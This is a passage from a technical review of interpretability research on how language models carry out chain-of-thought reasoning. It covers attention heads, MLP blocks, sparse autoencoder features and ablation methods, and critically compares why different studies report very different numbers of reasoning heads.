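In an informal follow-up on a forum, one researcher tested whether removing receiver heads changes which sentences matter. Removing 20 of them made planning sentences more important and calculations less so, whereas removing 20 random heads reduced the importance of most kinds of sentence. The test used a single problem, 12 continuations instead of 100, and one random set of heads. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten continuations that differ in meaning,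 and a sample of 12 will often contain fewer than that. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it can't show that receiver heads control planning.

### Heads that follow the reasoning while writing the answer

Reasoning models usually finish their chain of thought and then write a separate answer. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that connect the two in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the 7B and 1.5B distilled Qwen models. For each head, they measured how strongly the answer's tokens attended to the reasoning, averaged over 100 samples from each of two datasets. They call the strongest heads in the middle layers "Reasoning-Focus Heads". These overlapped little with the ten strongest induction heads or the ten strongest retrieval heads.

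As the model writes its answer, the attention of these heads often moves through the reasoning in the same order, from the beginning to a point where the model stops to check its work with a word such as "wait". When the reasoning contains a second solution, some heads follow both at once. A high average attention to the reasoning is not enough to show that a head follows it in this way. L0H22 in the Llama model also gives much of its attention to the reasoning, but spreads it almost evenly over punctuation and common words. It appears to favour the reasoning only because the reasoning makes up a long part of the text.

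Zhang and colleagues show how such a head might help explain a mistake. The 1.5B model had to simplify an expression to the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The right answer is $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the model wrote that C is 0 and dropped the last term. Just before this error, L16H2 attended strongly to an earlier statement that $0r^3$ is 0 and can be ignored. The model may have treated the constant as if it were the missing $r^3$ term. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one example, and Zhang and colleagues did not change the head's attention to see whether the error disappeared.

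They did test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, using pairs of questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon. They took the residual stream at the word where the reasoning gives the answer and copied it from one run into the other. This closed up to about half of the gap between the two runs' preferences. If the model favours 5 by a margin of 4 in one run and 6 by the same margin in the other, closing half of the gap leaves the two answers tied. The effect moved from the reasoning to the final answer in roughly the same middle layers where the Reasoning-Focus Heads are found.

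These patches show that the models use information from the reasoning, but not which heads carry it. A residual-stream patch transfers the output of every earlier component at once, and the relevant layers contain many heads besides the selected ones. Zhang and colleagues say they did not trace the components responsible. Shan and colleagues found a stronger dependence on the written steps in their counting task, but they did not isolate the heads either. When they erased the model's internal vectors for the list of records it had written, accuracy on the final count fell from 97 to 1 per cent in Qwen and from 70 to 15 per cent in Gemma. Erasing the vectors for the original records had no effect once the list was complete.

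### Selecting heads by whether the answer is right

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, chose heads by their effect on final answers instead of their attention. Their aim was to save memory. A model normally stores keys and values for every token it has read or written, which becomes expensive in a long chain of thought. They wanted to find which heads need access to all of that text and which can manage with the first few tokens and the most recent ones. They gave each set of keys and values an adjustable gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

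$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{local attention}$$

They then trained only the gates, using GRPO on 3,000 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. Right answers earned a reward, while a penalty pushed every gate towards 0. A gate should therefore stay open only if closing it leads to wrong answers.

Du and colleagues tested distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the thinking version of Qwen3-4B. Restricting the highest-ranked heads first reduced accuracy in the two distilled models much faster than starting with random heads or with heads chosen for retrieving facts. The models began to repeat themselves or gave wrong answers. In Qwen3-4B, restricting the retrieval heads caused a similar drop, so the distinction between reasoning and retrieval was less clear.

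Many heads need full access. The table gives the distilled Llama model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems after restricting the lowest-ranked heads to a local window, for two window sizes.

| Heads restricted | First 16 and last 64 tokens available | First 64 and last 256 tokens available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| 40% | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| 60% | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| 80% | 40.6 | 64.6 |

With the smaller window, keeping full access for the top fifth of heads preserved only about half of the original accuracy. The larger window recovered much of the loss, so accuracy also depended on some of the restricted heads attending to text only a few sentences back. Restricted heads can still use nearby text, so this intervention is milder than ablation. The experiment shows that some heads' access to distant text contributes to right answers, but not what they retrieve or whether the model could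 reason without the other heads.

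## Computation outside the heads: MLP blocks and sparse features

The removal tests by Dura and colleagues and in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* left the MLP blocks running, so they can't show that the heads carry out the reasoning alone. To find out what happens outside the heads, some researchers have patched MLP blocks. Others have studied features, which are patterns in the activations that can combine the outputs of many heads and blocks.

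### MLP blocks that apply the rule

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the computation to MLP blocks in their work on finite state automata. A finite state automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. In their hardest task, the state is an arrangement of five objects, and each input rearranges them. There are 60 possible inputs and 60 reachable states, so the rule covers 3,600 combinations of state and input, and 60 of these lead to each state. A model the size of GPT-2 small reads all the inputs, then writes the state that results from each one in turn.

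Patching individual late MLP blocks had much larger effects than patching individual heads. The last MLP block in the network accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's logit. The first MLP block also mattered at the position of the next input, which it helps to encode.

This comparison favours the MLP blocks, because each patch replaced either a whole block, which has 3,072 neurons in a model of this size, or just one of the 12 heads in a layer. If several heads deliver the same input, patching one of them will have little effect. A follow-up test suggests that the heads are needed as a group. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the next input, a probe's accuracy at reading that input from the last position fell from above 90 per cent to almost 0. The late blocks can't compute the next state without that input. This division of labour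 between heads and MLP blocks is close to the one in iteration heads.

Zhang and colleagues also examined individual neurons. Each neuron $j$ in an MLP block has an activation $m_j$, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector $v_j$. The block adds up their products:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j m_j(x)\, v_j$$

For each neuron, they ranked the 3,600 combinations by how much the neuron raised the logit of the correct next state. If at least 12 of the top 60 led to the same state, they assigned the neuron to that state. They assigned 90.0 per cent of neurons in the last block, 79.6 per cent in the second-to-last and 38.7 per cent in the third-to-last.

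However, the ranking partly guarantees this result, because it multiplies a neuron's activation by the logit that its fixed vector gives to the correct state. A neuron that was equally active for all 3,600 combinations would therefore match perfectly with whichever state its vector favours most. There is stronger evidence in the last block, where 79.7 per cent of the most active neurons at each step belonged to the state the model had to write, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance. Prompts also activated almost the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones if they did not.

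Training data affects how much the model depends on attention. When Zhang and colleagues put a wrong previous state into the text, the model's accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7 per cent, so it was relying on the state it appeared to have written. Training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6 per cent. The retrained model seemed to recover the true state by attending to an earlier position in its last layer. Blocking that attention reduced a probe's accuracy on the correct next state from above 90 per cent to almost 0 in the retrained model, but made little difference in the model trained without errors.

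The models also failed on sequences longer than those they were trained on. A model trained on up to 20 inputs got 99 per cent of sequences right at 20 inputs, 24 per cent at 24 and none at 30. The rule for a single step is the same at any length, so the errors are more likely to come from picking the wrong input than from misapplying the rule, although Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two.

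Other models track states differently. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models trained to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. Some models learned something like an associative scan, which merges neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements and then merges those. Others first used parity (whether the number of swaps is odd or even) to rule out some of the possible orders. Merging swaps from different positions requires attention at several stages, so the MLP account of one way of tracking states can't simply be extended to the others.

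### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons and heads are awkward units for explaining a model because many have several unrelated roles. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 per cent have at least two unrelated roles.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

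$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak or negative values to zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Top-K autoencoders drop the penalty and simply keep the $K$ strongest features.

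At the equals sign in "5 + 6 =", for example, an SAE might rewrite thousands of numbers as three active features: "a sum has just ended" at strength 8, "one of the numbers is 6" at strength 5, and "a number comes next" at strength 3. Researchers guess each label, or have a language model guess it, from the passages that activate the feature most.

Because the residual stream is a running total, a feature's input can be split by component. If $w_f$ is the row of the encoder that detects feature $f$, its input at layer $\ell$ is

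$$w_f \cdot x = w_f \cdot e + \sum_{\text{heads}} w_f \cdot a^{k,h} + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} w_f \cdot m^{k}$$

where $e$ is the token's starting vector and the sums cover all components up to layer $\ell$. A hundred heads can each contribute a little to one feature, and the SAE records only the total.

Kissane and colleagues trained each SAE on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, so every feature's vector has a separate part for each head. The length of head $k$'s part, divided by the sum of the lengths of all the parts, estimates that head's share of the feature. If one head's part has length 3 and the other three each have length 1, the first head's share is half. They trained on all the heads together because a separate SAE for each head would miss features that several heads write jointly.

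### Moving features between prompts in two Pythia models

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025), Chen, Plaat and van Stein used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the effect of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting in Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-2.8B, which has 32. For each GSM8K problem, the CoT prompt contained three fixed worked examples followed by the new question, while the direct-answer prompt contained only the question. Chen and colleagues recorded the residual stream at layer 2 of both models, at the last token of the prompt, and trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of prompt.

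They then replaced the strengths of $K$ features in the direct-answer run with those from the CoT run, decoded the result and let the model continue. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. They chose either the $K$ features that differed most between the runs or $K$ features at random. $K$ ranged from 2 to 128, and each condition used up to 1,000 problems.

In Pythia-2.8B, moving the two most different features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5 with the smaller set of features and more than 3.2 with the larger one. Moving more features brought these gains down to about 1.8 and 2.4, where they settled. In Pythia-70M, the same procedure lowered the log-probability by up to about 8 with the smaller set and 3 with the larger one. A gain of 2.5 multiplies a probability by about 12, but this could mean a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 12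 in 100,000. Chen and colleagues don't report how many answers became correct.

In Pythia-2.8B, random features often worked better than the features that differed most between the two runs. In one example, the improvement was apparently 4.3 with random features and 1.2 with the most different ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over many moderately active features, which choosing the largest differences misses. This is possible, but it doesn't fit easily with sparsity. They describe drawing the random features from the whole dictionary, where most features should be inactive in both runs, so moving two of them should usually change nothing.

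The autoencoder itself could have caused some of the gain, because decoding replaces the model's original activations with an imperfect reconstruction even if no features are transferred. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the baseline run also passed through the autoencoder, and their curves start at $K = 2$. Testing $K = 0$ would have shown how much of the change came from reconstruction alone.

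Using separate SAEs creates another problem, because ranking features by how much they differ makes sense only if feature 500 represents the same thing in both lists. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the order of an SAE's features is arbitrary. They trained pairs of SAEs on identical data with different random starting values, then matched their features as closely as possible. Only 42 per cent of features had a close match in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained with a strength penalty, the kind that Chen and colleagues used, were more consistent, but their features still have no fixed order.

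Even with perfect features, the experiment would not isolate the effect of written reasoning. The CoT run stops at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any steps of its own, and the direct-answer prompt has no examples. The moved features could therefore represent the question-and-answer layout or the presence of earlier arithmetic.

### What the two models can establish about scale

Chen and colleagues' procedure had opposite effects in the two models, which they describe as a clear scale threshold. But size isn't the only difference between the models. Layer 2 is about a third of the way through Pythia-70M and only about a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B, so the larger model has many more layers in which to use or correct the altered activations. A fairer comparison would patch both models at several matching relative depths.

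Two model sizes also can't show whether the change is gradual or happens at a threshold, or where that threshold would be. Testing this would require the intermediate Pythia models and several SAEs for each. It is unclear whether either model is large enough to benefit much from CoT. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* attributes the ability to "sufficiently large" models and reports its most striking result with a 540-billion-parameter model, nearly 200 times the size of Pythia-2.8B. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to larger models.

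Their other evidence for a scale effect is that CoT features in Pythia-2.8B were easier to explain than direct-answer features. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict when the feature would be active. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.056 for CoT features and −0.013 for direct-answer features. The difference is statistically significant, but even the descriptions of CoT features were almost useless for predicting when those features would be active.

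Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoid the problem of mismatched features by using one SAE for both runs. They let the model write its CoT, then compared the features active at the answer position with those active when it answered directly. They removed the shared features from the direct-answer run and measured the fall in the probability of the model's answer:

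$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{original stream}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{stream without shared features})$$

Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features did almost as much damage as removing an equal number of the strongest features. Removing other active features at random had almost no effect, even when this changed the stream by a similar amount.

In both model families that Wang and colleagues compared, Qwen3 (1.7 and 8 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion), the larger model generally showed larger effects. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the shared features accounted for 96 per cent of the effect of all active features in the larger Qwen model and 90 per cent in the smaller one. The difference looks gradual rather than like a threshold, though there are again only two sizes per family. Wang and colleagues also kept only questions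 on which the model gave the same answer with and without CoT, so their results concern features common to both ways of answering and leave out cases where written steps change the answer.

### Suppressing features in a reasoning model

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), Cheng, Lu and colleagues applied SAEs to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the no-thinking mode, they left the chain-of-thought section empty, so the model wrote only the solution. Park and colleagues used the same kind of switch to compare heads. Cheng and colleagues trained a Top-K SAE with 65,536 features for each mode, on the residual stream at layer 13.

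They describe thinking as sparse and intense, and no-thinking as more diffuse. Among the 20 most active features in each mode, average strength was about 9.0 with thinking and 11.7 without, while the maximum was about 75 with thinking and 60 without. These figures come from two separately trained SAEs with different training settings, so their scales may not match. Both SAEs also allow exactly 20 active features per token, so the modes can't differ in how many features are active at once.

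For the causal test, Cheng and colleagues chose the three features with the highest total activation on an easier mathematics competition. One of them, F4416, was active during trial calculations and at phrases such as "Wait, let's see". They suppressed each feature only while the model was writing its chain of thought.

| Measure | F28634 suppressed | F4416 suppressed | F8893 suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
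| Change in phrases such as "wait" or "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.17 | −19.38 | −4.33 |
| Change in use of LaTeX (mathematical typesetting code), per 1,000 tokens | −40.28 | −35.22 | −29.54 |
| Boxed final answers retained | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Change in output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Change in variety of vocabulary | −63% | −37% | −42% |

All three suppressions damaged mathematical formatting, but they affected the model's comments about its own progress differently. Cheng and colleagues infer that the same features support both reasoning and formatting, and conclude that CoT depends on finely balanced coordination between features "rather than a standalone reasoning module".

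Repetitive output could explain the formatting damage more simply than a shared representation of reasoning and layout. Without F28634, outputs were about 5.5 times as long and very repetitive. If such an output contained as much LaTeX as before, the amount per 1,000 tokens would still fall by about 82 per cent. A model that keeps repeating itself may also reach its length limit before it can box an answer.

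Cheng and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the answers or the effect of suppressing other, equally active features. The three features may be necessary for producing any coherent text, as L1H29 seems to be in Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a separate reasoning module, but suppressing the three most active features was unlikely to reveal one.

Features that seem to represent reasoning often respond to the words common in it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active in reasoning text than in ordinary text. Inserting a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They tested 248 of the others by having a language model write ordinary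 passages that activated the features and reword reasoning so that it did not activate them. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, though the standard was strict because a feature had to hold up against repeated attempts to find counterexamples. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone.

SAE features can be useful for changing a model's output without being units the model uses in its computation, so successful interventions don't establish that they are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing and 0.87 on interpretability, while the trained ones scored 0.72 and 0.90.

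### How a sparse feature can have distributed causes

Counting active features does not measure how many components produce them. Suppose a feature represents "the next number is 6" and affects later layers only when its input is above 4. Eight heads each contribute 0.5 and an MLP block contributes 2, for a total of 6. Removing one head leaves 5.5, so the feature stays on and the head looks unimportant. Removing any five heads leaves 3.5, which turns the feature off and has the same effect as suppressing it directly. The representation is sparse because only one feature is active, even though nine components contribute to it.

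An SAE trained on the last block of Zhang and colleagues' state-tracking model might represent each state with a single feature, even though dozens of neurons contribute to it. If the block has 3,072 neurons and 90 per cent of them divide evenly among 60 states, about 46 neurons support each state.

Conversely, a few heads can write to many features. In Llama-3-8B, L16H21 fetches the first number in a sum, whatever the number is. An SAE might use a different feature for each number, so this one head would write to hundreds of features, with a different one active on almost every problem.

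Wang and colleagues found that removing shared features had a large effect at most layers in the Qwen3 models, but mainly at layers 18 to 20 and 23 to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA. They describe the first pattern as distributed and the second as localised. But a large effect at many layers doesn't mean that all those layers compute something new, because the residual stream carries information forward, and a feature written once in an early layer could matter at every later layer.

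To connect features to model components, an experimenter would have to find a feature that matters to a written step and then measure how much each head and MLP block contributes to it. Kissane and colleagues' method measures these contributions for the heads within a layer. Neither the Pythia experiment nor the one on thinking modes traced its features back to components, so the results of both are consistent with either a few heads or hundreds supplying the information.

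## Why studies report such different numbers of heads

Experimenters have linked chain-of-thought to as few as five heads and to more than five hundred. The table lists the main counts and the meaning of "carry" each experiment tested.

| Study | Models | Heads reported | Share of all heads | Meaning tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 361–549 kept for each subtask | 35–54% | Self-contained, one word at a time |
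| *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, patching | Five Llama, Qwen and phi models | About 30 for each decision (in Llama-3.1-8B) | 3% | Restoring |
| The same work, removal | Four of the five | 10 or 16 for each decision | 1% | Necessary |
| Dura and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7–22 for each problem | 2–7% | Restoring (in part) and necessary |
| Bair and colleagues | Six Llama and Qwen models | 5 removed | 0.3–1% | Necessary |
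| Park and colleagues | Distilled Qwen 1.5B and 7B | About 5–10 removed | 0.6–3% | Necessary |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Distilled Qwen 14B | 256 or 512 removed | 13–27% | Necessary |
| Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 128 removed | 11% | Necessary |
| *Cognitive Mirrors* | Six Llama, Qwen and Yi models | 35–218 for each function | 5–20% | Chosen by a probe, then tested as necessary |

The figures of roughly 40 per cent from Dutta and colleagues, 3 per cent from patching and 0.5 per cent from Bair and colleagues could all be true of one model, because they measure different things. Dutta and colleagues measured how many heads are enough when the output of the others no longer depends on the problem. Patching measures how many heads pass on the difference between two prompts. Bair and colleagues looked for the few heads whose removal does the most damage.

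Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and 400 of them contribute to a reasoning step. If 370 of these do the same thing on the clean and corrupted prompts, patching can find only the other 30. If only 5 of the 400 lack backups, removing heads one at a time will find only those 5. Keeping a set of heads and removing all the others also removes the backups, so the set may need hundreds of heads to preserve the step.

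Differences between models can't fully explain the different counts. Three of the studies tested the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and their counts were 5 heads for school mathematics, about 30 for each logical decision and 59 for calculation.

### Zeros, averages and values from other prompts

Zero-ablation can push a head's output far outside its normal range. If a number in that output averages 10 and usually lies between 9 and 11, mean-ablation will usually change it by at most 1 and zero-ablation by at least 9. A change that large can hurt the model's performance even if the head contributes nothing to the reasoning, so zero-ablation tends to make more heads look necessary than mean-ablation does.

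The most recent evidence comes from Mishra, who used mean-ablation to rank heads but removed them by zeroing their weights. Heads ranked higher if mean-ablating them caused a larger increase in the model's loss on its written reasoning. (The loss is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability.) DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept about half of its accuracy on GSM8K after Mishra removed the 40 lowest-ranked of its 336 heads. When Mishra ranked the heads by the size of their weights instead, removing 40 left an accuracy of 1.2 per cent. A ranking based on mean-ablation can therefore help predict the effect of zeroing, although this doesn't show that the two methods would rank the heads in the same order.

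Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that zero-ablation may have caused some of the collapse in their removal tests. Their patching results are less likely to have this problem, because outputs from a corrupted prompt of the same form should stay close to the normal range.

Only Bair and colleagues compared mean-ablation and zero-ablation directly on the same heads. With their five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, mean-ablation did about nine tenths as much damage as zero-ablation, both on GSM8K and on direct arithmetic. This suggests that the choice of method matters little when so few heads are removed, but Dutta and colleagues, who removed hundreds, found zero-ablation too disruptive to use.

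The size of a self-contained set also depends on what the heads outside it still supply. *A Implies B* replaced the outputs of the heads outside its set of 13 with their outputs on another prompt, so those heads could still supply any information the two prompts shared. If it had replaced the outputs with zeros, the set would probably have needed many more heads.

### Backup heads

When an experimenter removes an important head, backup heads can compensate and make it look unimportant. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect. In GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found heads that copy the right name mainly after the experimenter removes the heads that usually copy it.

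Suppose heads P and Q both fetch the 6 in "5 + 6 =". Each normally contributes a signal of 1, but if we remove one, the other's signal rises to 1.9. The right answer's margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer is three times the total signal, minus 2.

| Heads removed | Total signal | Margin | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | – |
| P | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Q | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
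| P and Q | 0 | −2.0 | 6.0 |

Removing the heads one at a time suggests that the pair is worth 0.6, a tenth of its real value. Neither removal changes the answer, so an accuracy test would show no loss. With patching, if the corrupted prompt is "5 + 12 =", restoring P leaves Q still signalling 12, so each head would seem to account for about half of the effect. The two heads would therefore appear in a patching count but not in a count based on single removals.

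Nguyen and colleagues suspect that when they remove some reading heads, other reading heads compensate as backups. This could explain why their reading heads had weak effects, and why MMLU scores fell so much more when they removed the heads for all three decisions than for one. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, however, removing the heads for one decision already lowered MMLU scores more than removing random heads did. Removing three times as many heads could also do more damage without any backup. To settle the question, they would have to check whether the remaining heads change their outputs after the removal.

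Even without backup heads, the effects of individual heads may not sum to their combined effect. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compared Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning, using prompts with an empty thinking section. It copied one head's output at a time from the trained model into the original model as both processed the same text. In Qwen3-8B, copying L18H19 alone produced 44 per cent of the shift towards thinking mode that training had caused, while L25H28 produced 26 per cent and L20H5 17 per cent. These figures sum to 87 per cent, but the effects are not additive, so copying all three heads together could produce more or less than that.

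Mishra found a more extreme case among the neurons of MLP blocks in the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing 100 neurons together increased the loss on the written reasoning in 45 of 50 groups, but the effects of removing the same neurons one at a time added up to a decrease in all 50. Most of the single effects were too small to measure reliably, so the sums may be mostly measurement error. Heads are big enough to avoid this problem, but a long list of heads with tiny effects would raise the same doubt.

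### Where experimenters set the cut-off

Bair and colleagues fixed the size of their set at five heads, and the loss they measured depends on how they searched for those heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on GSM8K was 55.4 points with the five heads from a greedy search and 39.5 with those from one version of their regression. With their preferred version, raising the number of evaluations from 100 to 300 increased the average loss from 40.6 to 52.4 points. For each search, they also chose the settings whose list of heads caused the largest loss on a sample of 100 problems, then measured the loss on the full dataset. This is a sensible way to find vulnerable heads, but it doesn't estimate how many heads the model uses.

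Counts based on pruning depend on how much accuracy the experimenter is willing to lose. Mishra removed heads in order, starting with the least important, and found that accuracy stayed near its original level and then fell steeply. Accuracy halved after the removal of 40 and 44 heads in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, and 118 heads in each of two models with 7 billion. These were 12 to 15 per cent of each model's heads. Where accuracy falls this steeply, a slightly stricter or looser standard can change whether a head counts as dispensable.

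### One word or a whole solution

Mishra's models lost half their accuracy after losing less than a sixth of their heads, whereas Llama-2 7B lost about half of its heads on PrOntoQA and still got at least 88 per cent as many words right as before. The models and methods differ, but much of this contrast probably comes from how much the model had to write. Dutta and colleagues tested one word at a time, whereas Mishra's models had to write a whole solution. If a solution contains 150 tokens and the pruned model makes a fatal mistake at one token in 200, its chance of finishing correctly is

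$$0.995^{150} \approx 0.47$$

An error rate that one-word tests would hardly notice can therefore halve accuracy on complete problems.

The number of token positions at which heads are changed also affects comparisons between patching and removal. Nguyen and colleagues patched about 30 heads at the one token before a decision, which changes about 30 head outputs. In the removal test, they zeroed ten heads at every token of the prompt and answer. If the prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens, this changes 10,000 outputs. Because removal can change far more outputs with fewer heads, the number of heads alone is a poor measure of how concentrated the computation is.

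### Which outputs the score covers

A logit score and an accuracy score can rank the same heads differently. Suppose removing one head reduces the right answer's logit margin from 4 to 1, and removing another reduces it from 0.2 to −0.1. The first removal changes the logit score much more, but only the second makes the answer wrong. Patching studies usually report logits or probabilities, while most studies that remove heads report accuracy, so the two kinds of study would rank some heads differently even if everything else were equal.

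The choice of tokens to score can matter even more. Mishra first measured each head's importance by its effect on the final answer, with the written reasoning left in place. That reasoning usually states the answer, so the model only has to copy it, and removing most heads makes almost no difference to the loss. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, a single head accounted for 97 per cent of the total importance, so the ranking of the other heads was close to arbitrary. Removing 40 heads by this ranking left the model's score 27.6 points lower than removing 40 by a ranking based on the reasoning tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was not trained on reasoning traces, the difference was 32.2 points with 44 heads removed. An experimenter who scored only the answer tokens might have concluded that one head carries nearly all the reasoning.

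The ranking that gives lower loss can even give lower accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pruning by the answer-based ranking gave a slightly lower loss on the reasoning tokens than pruning by the reasoning-based ranking, but accuracy was 20.5 points lower. Mishra repeated this test only three times, and the 95 per cent interval for the accuracy gap runs from −7.4 to 38.4 points, so it is uncertain whether loss and accuracy really disagree here.

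### Random heads as a comparison

Removing the head that dominated Mishra's answer-based ranking reduced GSM8K accuracy from 60.4 to 2.6 per cent in the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, and removing the top head of the 7-billion-parameter version reduced it from 68.8 to 1.4 per cent. The random early head mentioned earlier, whose removal lowered accuracy by 45 points, was in the larger model. In the smaller model, removing random early heads changed accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction. Mishra draws no conclusion from these tests, partly because the models may have stopped producing coherent text.

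Bair and colleagues found universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B, including two (L1H29 and L1H31) whose removal ruins the model's performance on mathematics. A random draw of 30 heads has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of these two, and three draws have about a 16 per cent chance. An average of three draws can therefore mislead, because it will usually miss these heads and will greatly overstate the typical damage when it includes one.

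Nguyen and colleagues also ran a stricter control, in which they removed random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, matching the number in each layer and again averaging three draws. Removing the selected heads still damaged reasoning on the letter problems far more. This answers the main objection to drawing random heads from the whole network.

### Choosing heads with a probe

*Cognitive Mirrors* selected heads based on what a classifier could learn from their outputs. Its dataset, CogQA, started with 750 questions from five collections covering mathematics, common sense and logic. GPT-4o broke each question into subquestions and labelled each subquestion with one of eight functions, such as retrieval, calculation, inference or logical reasoning. Human annotators checked the results and kept 570 questions with 3,402 subquestions. For example, one question is about the price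 of an $80 newspaper subscription after a 45 per cent discount. Finding the $80 and the 45 per cent in the text counts as retrieval, and working out the $36 discount and the $44 price counts as calculation.

As each model answered a subquestion, the experimenters recorded the output of every head at up to five important tokens of the answer. They trained a classifier to predict the function from these outputs, and it was right for 75 to 85 per cent of test examples. They then estimated how much each head contributed to the prediction:

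$$I_j^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_j}\, x_j\right]$$

Here $x_j$ is the input from head $j$ and $\hat{y}_c$ is the classifier's score for function $c$. If a head's input is 3, and raising it by 1 would raise the "calculation" score by 0.02, the head's importance for that example is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06.

This score measures how useful a head is to the classifier, not to the language model. The answer to a calculation is often a bare number such as 36, so a head that merely responds to digits would help the classifier identify calculation. The experimenters also added the average output of the whole layer to each head's input, so a head may score well partly because of other heads in the layer.

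*Cognitive Mirrors* describes the heads it identifies as universally sparse. It counted heads up to the point where the curve of ranked scores flattens out, which gave between 5.2 and 19.5 per cent of heads per function across the six models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and the lists for its eight functions contain 828 entries in total. The number of different heads could be much smaller because the lists may overlap, but the paper doesn't report it. The cut-off also changes which functions look sparse. In this model, inference involves the fewest heads of any function (3.4 per cent) with a fixed threshold of 0.01, but 13.6 per cent with the curve-based cut-off, more than twice as many as calculation.

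To test whether the heads matter, the experimenters reduced the heads' outputs almost to zero and checked whether the model's answers changed. Their "accuracy" is the share of answers that stayed similar to the originals in wording or meaning, so a wrong answer that became right would count as a loss. The table shows this share for some of the comparisons.

| Model and function | Selected heads masked | Random heads masked |
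|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | 8.2% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logical reasoning | 4.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, calculation | 66.2% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, calculation | 80.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, logical reasoning | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| Yi-1.5-6B, calculation | 43.8% | 43.8% |

The retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B clearly matter much more than random ones, and disabling selected heads also did more damage than disabling random ones in most of the other comparisons. The exceptions are the last three rows, which all involve calculation or logic. The logic percentages match counts out of 64 questions, so the two Qwen3-8B figures differ by one question.

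The evidence that each group serves only its own function is also mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that require remembered knowledge, masking the retrieval heads changed more answers than masking the knowledge heads did (33.3 per cent of answers stayed the same, against 38.4 per cent). Mishra also tried to isolate heads specific to reasoning by subtracting each head's importance on matched text without reasoning. The new ranking differed from the ordinary importance ranking about as much as it changed when Mishra recalculated it on other data. In the one model family tested, the heads that mattered to reasoning were largely the heads that mattered generally.

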